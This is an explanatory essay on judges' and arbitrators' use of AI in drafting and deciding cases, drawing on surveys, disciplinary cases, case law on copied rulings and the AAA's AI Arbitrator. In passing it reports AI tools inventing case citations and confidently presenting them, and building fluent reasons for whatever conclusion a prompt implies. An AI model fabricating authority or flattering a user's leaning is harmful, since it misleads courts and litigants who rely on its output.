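How much the tool decides depends on what the judge writes in the blank. In the injury case, a judge might write only that the man sued in time. The tool then has to choose a reason, perhaps that the deadline ran from his diagnosis, not the accident. That choice could matter more to later cases than the result. If the judge writes that the deadline ran from the diagnosis and explains why the leading case requires this, the tool has little left to choose. Schlegel's framework permits both versions, though he separately warns against using AI to interpret controlling precedent or resolve an ambiguous legal standard.

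Another sample prompt describes a passage as too conclusory and instructs the tool to "expand factual basis for clarity". A tool that follows this instruction picks the facts that support the result. The judge still checks that the facts are true, but a true fact can be irrelevant, and the tool may leave out facts that weigh against the result.

The guide also doesn't make clear when the judge decides. The judge finds a direction in the first phase, then reads an AI memo and AI arguments for both sides, and has a settled position by the fifth phase. That may be sensible, since a judge should stay open to persuasion until the end. But a judge following the guide could start with a weak leaning, change it after reading the AI's arguments, and still have "decided" before asking for a draft.

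### What judges report doing

The best figures for American judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which more than 60% of judges reported using AI. The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, emailed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges in December 2025. Replies came from 112 judges (22.3%), including only six appeals judges. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, or less willing to admit using it.

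The 60% figure comes from a question about how often judges used each of 12 named products "in your work as a judge". It includes the 19.6% who used none of them more often than "rarely". Only 22.4% used any of them weekly or daily. A separate question, "Do you use AI for the following use cases", let judges select as many as applied. The numbers of judges in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

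| Use that judges could select | Share of 110 judges | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Review documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Draft documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | 8 |
| Inform decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Edit documents filed in cases, such as opinions | 2.7% | 3 |
| Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Make decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
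| "I don't use AI in my work" | 51% | 56 |

These answers don't fit the rule very well. If judges let AI draft but not decide, many should have reported using it to draft orders and opinions, and none should have chosen the two entries about decisions. Instead, more judges reported using AI to inform decisions than to draft anything filed in a case. The numbers are tiny, and the survey didn't define its terms, so a judge who found a useful precedent with AI might reasonably have selected "inform decisions". Some judges also answered loosely, since 15 of those who said they didn't use AI in their work had just reported using one of the named tools. Still, the survey suggests that federal judges use AI mainly for research and reading, before there is a decision to write up.

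Judges know less about how their staff use AI. They reported that others in 39.8% of chambers used it for legal research, but several said they weren't sure whether their staff used it at all. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it and about a quarter had no official policy. A judge who doesn't know that a clerk is using AI can't make sure the decision comes first.

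Interviews with judges are more reassuring. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some had tried drafting opinions with AI, but only after deciding the case themselves. Several compared the tool to an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. The researchers chose early adopters and relied on the judges' own accounts, so the interviews are better evidence of what careful users aim for than of what judges generally do.

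Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who helped write both the survey and the 2025 guidelines, told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has reached his judgment. He also uses AI much earlier. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He calls it "an extra set of eyes" and does his own preparation. But whether a remark appears discriminatory may be close to the question he has to decide, and a remark the tool misses will be harder to find among hundreds of pages.

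Patterson's court in Florida is testing AI tools and uses them to check whether the law in a party's papers is good law. He described starting from an AI draft and adding relevant facts, more case law or "findings that you want to make". If a judge makes some findings of fact after the draft exists, part of the decision comes after the draft, even if the judge already knew who would win. Patterson insists on human oversight and tells his staff not to let the tool's judgment replace their own.

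### When AI errors reach a ruling

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with errors that they later traced to AI. Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The state's lawyers found that his order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a lawsuit by investors. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that Neals attributed the ruling's fabricated case law to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission.

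Wingate (2025) told the head of the courts' administrative office in a letter that a law clerk had used a tool called Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several rounds of review, but someone posted an early version by mistake, and the court replaced it three days later. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases. Neals banned generative AI in his chambers for legal research and drafting court documents.

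Wingate maintained that the errors came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect his core legal reasoning or the judgment. If so, a person decided the case, as this view requires, and only the drafting went wrong. No one can check this from his letter, because he did not say when he reached the result or what he told the clerk before the drafting began. The errors also went beyond wording. An order that describes allegations nobody made gives the parties reason to doubt that the judge weighed the allegations they did make, even when the explanation is that the wrong file was issued.

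Both cases also show that AI can get into a ruling without the judge choosing to use it. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who also helped write the guidelines, uses AI for the first drafts of some orders. She warned in the Bloomberg Government article that new interns learned to write with AI in law school and may assume they can do the same in chambers. The line between drafting and deciding is a rule for a judge's own conduct, but judges still need ordinary supervision and checking to keep an intern's unapproved draft out of the official record.

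### Who enforces the line

An appeals court can correct a bad ruling. The ABA Journal reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. But an appeals court reviews the ruling itself, so a well-reasoned ruling with real citations would probably survive even if AI had done the reasoning for the judge.

Appendix 9 alone can't justify disciplining a judge because, as Lebovits explains, the committee that produced it has no power to set ethical standards. But New York's binding conduct rules already forbid judges to delegate their decisions, so the Commission on Judicial Conduct could in theory act against a judge who let AI decide a case, if it found out.

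A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge's order to contain "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that don't exist. The commission would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide on any penalty. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session and says it is the first of its kind in the country.

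The bill addresses a different problem than Appendix 9 does. A judge who spent a week on a case but missed one invented citation could face discipline under the bill, while one who asked a chatbot who should win and copied out a properly cited answer would not, although the general conduct rules would still apply. The bill's definition also seems to leave out many of the errors in Wingate's order, such as the wrong parties and the invented allegations, because those were false statements about the case rather than the law.

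One practical reason to write the law this way is that anyone with a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist, while proving that a judge failed to think would require evidence from inside the judge's chambers. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, gives another reason in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. He calls it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a nonexistent case, because judges take full responsibility for rulings that bear their names. Penalties for invented cases enforce that responsibility, but they do little to stop a judge from letting AI decide the case.

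### Could an outsider tell that the judge decided first?

An outsider can sometimes tell whether the judge decided before using AI. If a judge announces the result and the reasons in open court and later uses AI to write them up, the transcript shows that the decision came first, and anyone can compare that transcript with the written order. But many rulings are issued weeks or months after the hearing, with no earlier statement of the result to compare them with.

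The finished text is poor evidence of whether AI was used. In England, a lawyer complained that a draft judgment by Mr Justice Sweeting had serious inaccuracies that suggested the use of AI. Sweeting replied that he had made the mistakes himself, under pressure. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office's *Mr Justice Derek Sweeting* (2026) records that the investigating judge found no evidence of AI and that Sweeting received a formal warning for long delays in two cases. An overworked person can write a bad draft, and a careful editor can remove every sign of AI from a machine's draft. Lebovits adds that detection software both misses AI text and flags human text as AI.

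Better evidence comes from records of how the ruling developed, such as emails with clerks, earlier drafts and logs of what people typed into the tool. New York may have unusually good access to this evidence because Microsoft's system logs and keeps the prompts that judges enter through their court accounts. Lebovits warns that court administrators can retrieve these prompts for disciplinary purposes. If a judge had asked the tool which side should win, the logged prompt would be strong evidence that the judge had crossed the line from drafting to deciding with AI.

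A log that looks proper proves much less. Suppose the first prompt is an instruction to draft an order denying a motion for three stated reasons. The judge may have worked out those reasons over several days. But a clerk may have written the prompt, or the judge may have settled on the reasons a minute earlier after skimming an AI summary. The log shows that someone had a result in mind before the drafting started, but the parties also want to know whether the judge reached that result and how carefully.

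Judges could also disclose how they used AI. In England and Wales they have no general duty to describe how they prepared a judgment, but one tribunal judge, McNall, did so voluntarily. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him saying that this was his first decision using AI and that it seemed appropriate to explain how. Such a statement lets the parties ask whether the summary missed anything, but they still have to take the judge's word about when the judge used AI and when the judge reached a decision.

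A judge could write a short, dated note of the result and the main reasons before opening the tool. This would take a few minutes and give an investigator something to compare with the final ruling. If the reasons differed, the judge could explain why. None of the 11 boxes on Schlegel's checklist is for such a note, and Appendix 9 doesn't require a judge to decide before requesting a draft.

Even an honest note would only record when the judge believed the case was decided. Experiments on people who review AI drafts can test how firmly such a belief holds once a polished draft arrives. The judge's first answer may also be wrong without anything in the process revealing it. A judge who writes the reasons without AI may get stuck and reconsider. Schlegel's prompts ask the tool to argue each side in turn, and a tool that can do that can also write fluent reasons for a result the judge would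 have struggled to justify.

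## Third view: drafting is part of deciding

Supporters of the third view doubt that a judge has finished deciding a case by the time drafting begins. Judges often work out what they think while trying to write it down, and sometimes discover that they were wrong. If AI writes up the result, as the second view allows, a judge may never discover the mistake, even after choosing the winner alone and reading the draft with care.

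Better AI would not resolve this objection. A better model should invent fewer cases, but it will also write more convincing reasons for a weak ruling. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, assumes that courts will have highly effective writing tools and asks how they would affect judges' opinions.

### When an opinion will not write

Judges sometimes choose a result, then find that their reasons for it fail when written out. They conclude that the opinion "will not write", a phrase Re takes from Posner. Re also quotes Roger Traynor, a California Supreme Court justice, who called writing "thinking at its hardest" and said he knew no better test of a solution.

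Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair and sues the landlord. The judge thinks the tenant should win because the landlord knew about the stair. To write the opinion, the judge has to say how the landlord knew, and the only evidence is an email from the tenant to a managing agent. The judge checks the dates and finds that the landlord had dismissed the agent a month before the email. Now the judge needs a reason why telling a former agent counts as telling the landlord, and there may not be one.

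If the judge had instead told a program to draft a ruling for the tenant on the ground that the landlord knew, the program might have written that the tenant notified the landlord through the landlord's agent. The email is real and the sentence reads well, so a judge who already believes the landlord knew has little reason to question it.

Re accepts that a judge working with AI will sometimes have the same problem and find that an opinion "wouldn't AI-write", but expects this to happen less often because AI makes it easier to produce a plausible opinion for almost any position. Re also describes a slower loss. A judge who holds back sarcasm in opinion after opinion may become more courteous, whereas one who gives a program a standing instruction to be polite could get equally courteous opinions without changing at all.

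Most of the evidence for this view comes from judges describing their own work. Posner and Traynor were also unusually gifted writers. A judge who has ruled on two hundred similar motions probably learns little from writing up the next one.

### How a draft sets the frame

A draft contains choices, such as which question to take first and which facts to treat as background. In the stair case, two drafts could be accurate in every sentence and still frame the case differently. A draft that opens with the tenant's email makes the case about notice, while one that opens with a repair clause in the lease makes it about the contract.

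In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, warns that AI may frame the issues so persuasively that a reviewer stops asking whether another framing fits the case better. Artigliere concludes that checking a finished draft is necessary but not enough, and that a person also has to exercise judgment while selecting the materials, writing the prompt and asking what is missing. Artigliere calls following a rule, or picking the answer that looks most defensible, calculation, not judgment. Judgment also means tolerating uncertainty long enough to find out whether the first answer holds up. A polished draft shortens that time because it gives the impression that someone has already understood the case.

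Artigliere does not go as far as the third view. Artigliere would let lawyers use AI for a first draft if they stay fully engaged, and the article carries a notice that generative AI assisted with it. The advice for judges is stricter. AI may help organize the two sides' submissions, but the judge must independently find the facts, apply the law and explain the ruling.

Schlegel, whose guide has AI draft rulings once the judge has a position, also partly supports this view. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel observes that AI tools tend to build on whatever conclusion a prompt implies. This suits a lawyer, who wants the best case for one side, but it can reinforce a judge's confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Schlegel therefore tells judges to read the record, hear the arguments and work through the hard questions before turning to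 AI.

This advice doesn't fully solve the problem. Schlegel's sample prompt for a ruling tells the tool whether to grant or deny a request and why, so the prompt already contains the conclusion. Deciding first keeps the tool from choosing the outcome, but if the judge has decided wrongly, the tool will make the mistake look right.

### Judges who keep AI out of the writing

Some judges who like AI still won't let it draft their rulings. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes in *Judges On AI* how she uses it for a quick primer before a technical expert testifies. In her chambers, AI does not draft opinions, evaluate evidence or recommend outcomes. She takes a similar precaution with her clerks. Before she reads a bench memo, she studies the issues and forms a preliminary view to test the memo against.

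Judges on the UK Supreme Court typically write their own judgments. Smith's *No judicial drones* reports on a 2025 study in which Solovey, Flanagan and Chen spoke to twelve British judges, five of them from that court. One judge said that nobody else would write any part of a judgment they handed down. An assistant might research the law or prepare a chronology, but the judge would then go to the cases and individual documents while writing, so writing was partly a way to make sure the judge read them.

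The same group of judges did not want to keep AI out of every court. They thought it might help busy courts with first drafts of judgments, and might even resolve some small claims by itself. Supreme court judges hear relatively few cases and have time to write, but a judge with thirty housing cases in a day does not. The senior judges' practice is some evidence that writing matters to people who have time for it, but most courts could not simply copy it.

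Re suggests that courts draw some of their authority from writing their own reasons, and that they could lose that authority if anyone with a chatbot could produce an equally impressive opinion. Re therefore expects that some courts may bar AI writing tools partly to protect their own standing.

### What a good brief used to prove

In *Vibe lawyering*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney at a California appeals court, extends the argument to lawyers. Mixon is happy to let AI write a form contract or a routine motion that a firm has filed many times before. A brief with a new argument is different, because the lawyer works out the argument by writing it. A clear, well-built brief with an honest account of its weak points used to be good evidence that its author had done the thinking, since there was no easier way to produce one. AI now offers an easier way, and Mixon concludes that such a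 brief "has stopped being proof of anything".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 70 out of 100 lawyers think hard about their cases, and 90% of them write a good brief, compared with 10% of the other 30. That makes 63 good briefs from lawyers who thought hard and 3 from those who didn't, so a judge who reads a good brief can be about 95% sure that its author thought hard about the case. If AI raises the second group's rate to 90% as well, that group writes 27 good briefs, and the judge can be only 70% sure, the same as before reading the brief.

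A strong brief was never quite as good evidence of the signing lawyer's own thinking as Mixon suggests. Partners have long signed briefs that associates wrote, so a strong brief proved only that somebody had thought about the case. But that person usually worked at the firm and could explain the argument to whoever presented it in court. Mixon expects the difference to show when a judge asks about the assumption behind the third argument and the lawyer remembers the paragraph but can't reconstruct the reasoning. Many cases end without oral argument, though, so judges often have no chance to ask.

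Mixon proposes a "pre-prompt test" in which a lawyer writes the argument in a single paragraph, in their own words and badly if need be, before opening the tool. This takes ten minutes, and a lawyer who can't do it hasn't done the thinking yet. A judge could use the same test. It would be more demanding than a note of the result, because the judge would have to write out the steps that connect the reasons to the result.

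### Clerks have written opinions for decades

If writing is part of deciding, American judges have long delegated part of their decisions. Re notes that anonymous clerks "ghostwrite" the vast majority of judicial opinions. The clerks usually discuss the result with the judge first. Re compares the arrangement to a painter's studio in which apprentices do much of the painting and the master signs. Few people think the clerks have been deciding the cases.

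This is the main objection to the third view, and a strong one, but it does not show that the choice of writer makes no difference. According to Re, U.S. Supreme Court opinions have become longer and more alike, with more citations, as the justices have acquired clerks and laptops. The legal system has accepted those changes as a tradeoff for getting through the work.

Courts have also ruled on a harder version of the question, in which the judge copies the text from one of the parties. That text is partisan, and often nobody discussed it with the judge beforehand.

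### Four courts on copied rulings

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), which LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) quotes at length. A woman sued a city for job discrimination. The trial judge issued a short memorandum with the essential findings in her favor and asked her lawyer to draft a fuller set consistent with it. The city responded to the draft at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from the lawyer's. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions". It added that even findings copied word for word belong to the court, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous.

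*Clifford v. Klein*, a 1983 Maine case that LLRX also quotes, shows why the memorandum mattered. The trial judge asked the winning side to write the findings but gave no indication of why it had won. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the evidence was too extensive and conflicting for the lawyer to have guessed the judge's reasons. The two cases give a rough standard for prompts. A judge who gives a program the essential findings and asks for a full draft resembles the judge in *Anderson*, while one who types only "rule for the plaintiff" is closer to the judge in *Clifford*.

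The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit was stricter about whole opinions in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004). A man on probation had murdered John Bright's daughter, and Bright sued the county, the city and several officials. Before Bright's response was due, the trial judge indicated at a conference that he planned to dismiss the case. The defendants then sent in a proposed opinion, and the judge issued it almost unchanged, striking one sentence and adding one section. The opinion rejected some of Bright's claims on a ground the defendants had never raised in their motions.

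The test in *Bright* was whether the trial judge had exercised independent judgment, and the appeals court found no evidence that he had. The court explained that an opinion is "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". It sent the case back for a fresh review even though the trial judge had followed the order the second view recommends, with the result first and the draft afterward. However, the case is not a clean test of that order, because he had also made up his mind before hearing from one side.

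England's Court of Appeal was more forgiving in *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013). A trading firm sued a father and son over losses of more than €2 million and won. For his judgment, the judge had taken the Word file of the closing submissions by the firm's lawyer, kept all the headings and made small changes. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), the father and son calculated the often-quoted figure that 94% of the judgment was copied, and Lord Justice Underhill was inclined to agree. Underhill called the method "thoroughly bad practice", but the court dismissed the appeal because it decided, with some hesitation, that the judge had performed his essential role and given clear enough reasons.

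The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. He copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions without acknowledgment. The Supreme Court presumed that the judge had acted with integrity. It would reject that presumption only if the copying would lead a reasonable, well-informed observer to conclude that he had not thought about the case or had not decided it independently and impartially. The judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions and stated the final conclusions in his own words, so the Court found that the copying did not make the process unfair.

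In all four cases the copied text was only evidence of whether the judge had thought about the case, and in three of them the ruling was not set aside for copying. This supports the objection well. Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* reports a practical reason from Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, who said that judges are busy and would rewrite every proposition in their own words only in an ideal world.

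But these tests set the minimum a ruling needs to survive an appeal. The Canadian court largely agreed with the third view on good practice. BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court* quotes the court's statement that judges who have to give their reasons in their own words are more likely to think for themselves about the issues and "come to grips with them". The court thought this mattered most in complex cases with disputed facts and less where the answer was clear. But a judge may find out which kind of case it is only by trying to write the opinion.

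The outcome in *Cojocaru* suggests as much. The Supreme Court approved the process but cleared four of the five defendants, mostly because the trial judge was wrong about what caused the injury. For example, he had held the nurse liable for reacting too slowly, although the evidence showed that the doctors could not have delivered the child in time to prevent permanent brain damage. The copying may not have caused the mistakes, since judges who write every word also make mistakes about causation. But a plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to point out such a gap, and a judge who had to explain in his own words how a faster nurse would have prevented the damage might well have noticed it.

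The decisions on copying also relied on two safeguards that AI drafts lack. First, the city in *Anderson* saw the proposed findings and could answer them, whereas the parties normally never see what a program wrote for a judge. Second, copying from a brief is easy to prove. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) quotes Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the *Crinion* judges, who said that technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. The losing side can compare the judgment with the brief, but it has no AI draft to compare it with.

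AI removes one of the worst features of these cases, because the text doesn't come from someone working for a party, but an impartial source of text is not enough. In *University of Alberta v. Chang*, the judgments under appeal consisted of passages pasted from both sides' written arguments, and Alberta's appeal court ordered a new hearing so that the matters could receive "a proper adjudication" (ABlawg, 2012).

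### How a clerk differs from a program

Supporters of the third view reply that delegating to a clerk keeps most of what they value. A clerk who spends two weeks drafting an opinion may discover that the intended result can't be justified, and can tell the judge. The judge can also ask why a case is missing or whether the clerk really believes the fourth paragraph. The clerk has reason to answer honestly because he or she works for the judge and wants a good reference.

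Hinkley, a judge in Alberta, draws a similar contrast in *Do not delegate the thinking*. A junior lawyer who can't find a case on point says so, while a language model "will invent one and present it with confidence". A model connected to a legal database is less likely to do this, but Re's point about friction would hold even for a model that never invented anything. Clerks have stubborn opinions and writing habits, and new clerks arrive regularly. A judge used to a tool that carries out every instruction smoothly will meet less resistance and will probably reconsider less often.

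Judges can ask an AI program for objections to its own draft and get them in seconds. As Re notes, a judge who asks for the best opposing arguments before deciding may deliberate better than one working alone. An overworked clerk who admires the judge may raise no objections. But a good clerk will object without being asked, and a judge who feels sure of the answer is the least likely to ask. Re suggests a rule that would keep judges from using strong AI writing tools until they had grappled with the arguments on both sides. The rule would put that work before the draft, but it couldn't guarantee that the judge would reconsider once the draft came back.

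### Two invented cases in a signed order

Copying text also copies its mistakes. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), which LLRX includes, a trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its typing errors. The resulting decision referred throughout to numbered "Facts" that appeared only in a separate document, which the judge had not adopted. The appeals court was still certain that he had read the brief, because he had made changes in some 94 places.

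*Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, shows a more serious failure. Watkins (2025) explained for the appeals court that a husband had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by a published notice. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court found that the judge's order cited two cases that do not exist.

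The order appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, who had already cited the same two cases in a filing opposing the wife's request. The cases had apparently been carried from that filing into the proposed order, and then into the ruling the judge signed. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer did not address it and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fake or irrelevant. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could, and ordered a new hearing. It suspected that AI had been used but made no finding on that or on who had put the cases into the order.

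A few minutes with a legal database would have caught both cases, so the problem in *Shahid* was partly a failure to check. Eleven days later, a trial judge elsewhere in the state issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. But a judge who had tried to explain in writing why those two cases defeated the wife's claim would have had to look them up, which signing the lawyer's explanation did not require.

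The wife was also lucky that the mistakes were so obvious. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeals courts ordinarily presume that the trial judge acted properly. In *Cuyler v. Allstate* (2007), a man who objected to an order that the insurer's lawyer had drafted lost for that reason. In *Shahid*, the invented cases were enough to overcome the presumption. If the lawyer had cited two real cases that didn't quite fit, and the judge had signed just as quickly, the order might well have stood.

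### When the words are the evidence

Witness statements are the clearest case in which nobody but the witness should supply the words. In many courts outside the United States, a witness's written statement largely replaces the first round of questioning at trial, and lawyers usually help to prepare it. Under English procedure, the statement should be in the witness's own words where practicable.

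A witness might say, "I think the light had probably changed by then." An AI tool asked to tidy this up might write, "The light had changed." This is shorter and clearer, but it removes the doubt that the other side's lawyer would have wanted to ask about. The wording can't be separated from the content here, because the doubt is part of what the witness knows.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales in Australia took this position in a practice note that came into force in February 2025. It bars people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's evidence. The statement must also disclose that nobody used AI in these ways. The rule is strict, since it seems to apply even to a nervous witness who only wants help with grammar. Lawyers can also edit out a witness's doubts, but they know what the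 witness originally said and can be questioned about the changes. A witness alone with a chatbot may not notice that the meaning has changed.

The wording of a judge's opinion can matter in a similar way to the wording of evidence. Re points out that courts, unlike legislatures, tend to merge their orders with their explanations. An appeals court may send a case back for proceedings "consistent with this opinion", and later courts take much of a ruling's legal rule from the reasons the court gave. Suppose the judge in the stair case thought only that a landlord must repair a known defect "within a reasonable time", but the opinion says "promptly". Lawyers will argue over that word in the next case, and if a program chose it and the judge didn't notice, nobody decided what it should mean.

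## Fourth view: AI may decide some disputes

Supporters of the fourth view can accept that writing a ruling is part of deciding a case. They conclude that AI should do both in some disputes. Their argument doesn't require AI to match a careful judge with plenty of time, because few people with small disputes get that. Many get a few minutes with a judge who has many other cases that day, and others drop good claims because pursuing them would cost more than they are worth.

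The best-known version of the argument is *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) by Eugene Volokh, an American law professor. Volokh argued that people should judge a decision by its quality, whoever or whatever produced it. He imagined a contest in which evaluators compare opinions by human judges and an AI without knowing which is which. If the AI does at least as well as the average human, he saw no good reason to refuse its decisions.

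Supporters add that a court can test a machine in ways it can't test a judge. It can give a model the same eviction case a thousand times, changing only the tenant's name, and correct the model if the results change. Supporters also note that two companies may already agree to hand a dispute to a private decision-maker with no legal training, or to settle it by tossing a coin. They see little reason why the companies may not agree to use a program instead, provided the loser can appeal to a person.

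Some senior judges accept part of this. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports in more detail on their discussions with twelve British judges. One participant could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take away their children. A participant suggested that society might insist on a human decision about children even if AI would decide better, which would limit Volokh's test to cases like the car dispute.

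### Models and judges on the same cases

Eric Posner, a law professor and the son of the judge quoted earlier, has twice worked with Shivam Saran to compare language models with real judges. *Judge AI* (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 federal judges, who ruled on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The file varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. The reverse was true of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and prompts meant to make it rule more like a judge failed.

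Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested 61 federal judges and GPT-5 on which state's law should govern a claim. GPT-5 gave the answer that the researchers thought legal doctrine required every time, compared with 52% for the judges. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule and others a flexible standard, and a judge who gives an unexpected answer under a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. The experiment also supplied the facts, which a trial judge usually has to find.

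A perfect score for following the law doesn't necessarily mean that an AI judges well. Suppose a building contract requires written notice of extra work within seven days, and a contractor gives notice on the eighth because a flood had closed the owner's office. Under a strict reading, the contractor loses the whole payment. One of the British judges said that part of a judge's job is to notice when logic is leading to a result that "looks wrong".

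Supporters reply that a judge who bends the rule for a likable contractor may not bend it for a rude one, and the war crimes experiment supports this worry. Two companies that negotiated a seven-day deadline may also want someone to enforce it as written. This reply is good for commercial contracts but much weaker for sentencing, where the law often directs the judge to weigh a person's circumstances.

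Picking the right answer may also be easier than writing a ruling. In November 2025 Polish researchers reported testing GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Polish model on the entrance exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal board. The models did adequately on the knowledge test, but none passed the part that required a written ruling. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result shows only what models could do in 2025.

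### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The most developed attempt to put AI close to a binding decision is in arbitration, a private process in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute in a ruling called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large nonprofit provider, opened its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes on November 3, 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The tool now also takes commercial cases. Each case must have only two parties and no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use the tool.

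Suppose a roofer claims that a builder owes $40,000 for extra work. Each side submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps that follow.

| What the AI produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and law | The parties, who can confirm or edit them |
| Summaries of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
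| Summaries of the key issues for decision | The arbitrator, who can edit them |
| An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator, who can give feedback |
| A proposed award | The arbitrator, who revises it as needed and issues the final award |

The early checks address the common complaint that the decision-maker never understood the argument, but they confirm only that the AI has described each side's case fairly. If the roofer says the builder approved the work by phone and the builder denies it, both sides can accept an accurate summary and still disagree about whether the builder approved the work. The AAA keeps out many such disputes by excluding live witnesses, though a file of emails can also contain conflicting accounts.

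*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the AAA trained the system to analyze disputes using its past construction awards and had experts refine it. The parties see neither the AI's analysis of the issues nor its draft award, so if the AI misreads the contract in either one, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works, and the AAA's figures don't measure whether the awards are right. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA cites "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators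 Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different AAA estimate, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would save 40–50% of the time.

The AAA has also introduced a simulator that takes one party's submission and produces a nonbinding outcome. The AAA hopes people who try the tool with nothing at stake will be less reluctant to use it in a real dispute.

### Does the arbitrator decide or approve?

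The AAA is firm that a human decides. It promises "100% Human Judgment" on its website, and one of its officials told Akin's *International Arbitration* that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". Other descriptions give the AI a larger role. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes a speaker as saying that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment".

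Judgment involves both making a choice and taking responsibility for it, and the AI Arbitrator can separate the two. The AI makes the first choice on every key issue, and the human takes responsibility for the result. Whether the human also chooses depends on how they use the draft. An arbitrator who reads the contract and emails, forms a view and then compares it with the AI's analysis has decided the case. If the arbitrator only reads a clear ten-page draft, finds no mistakes and signs it, they have reviewed the AI's choice, as a partner reviews a good associate's memo.

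Schlegel tells judges to settle on a position first, but the AAA's published steps do not require the arbitrator to reach a result before reading the AI's analysis. The arbitrator may edit everything, so the process allows independent judgment but does not ensure it.

Travers Smith, another law firm, would like parties to know how often human reviewers confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. That figure would help but be hard to interpret. If arbitrators never changed the winner in 200 cases, the AI might have been right every time, or the arbitrators might have deferred to it. The AAA could learn more by also giving some of the files to arbitrators who never see the AI's draft, then comparing the results.

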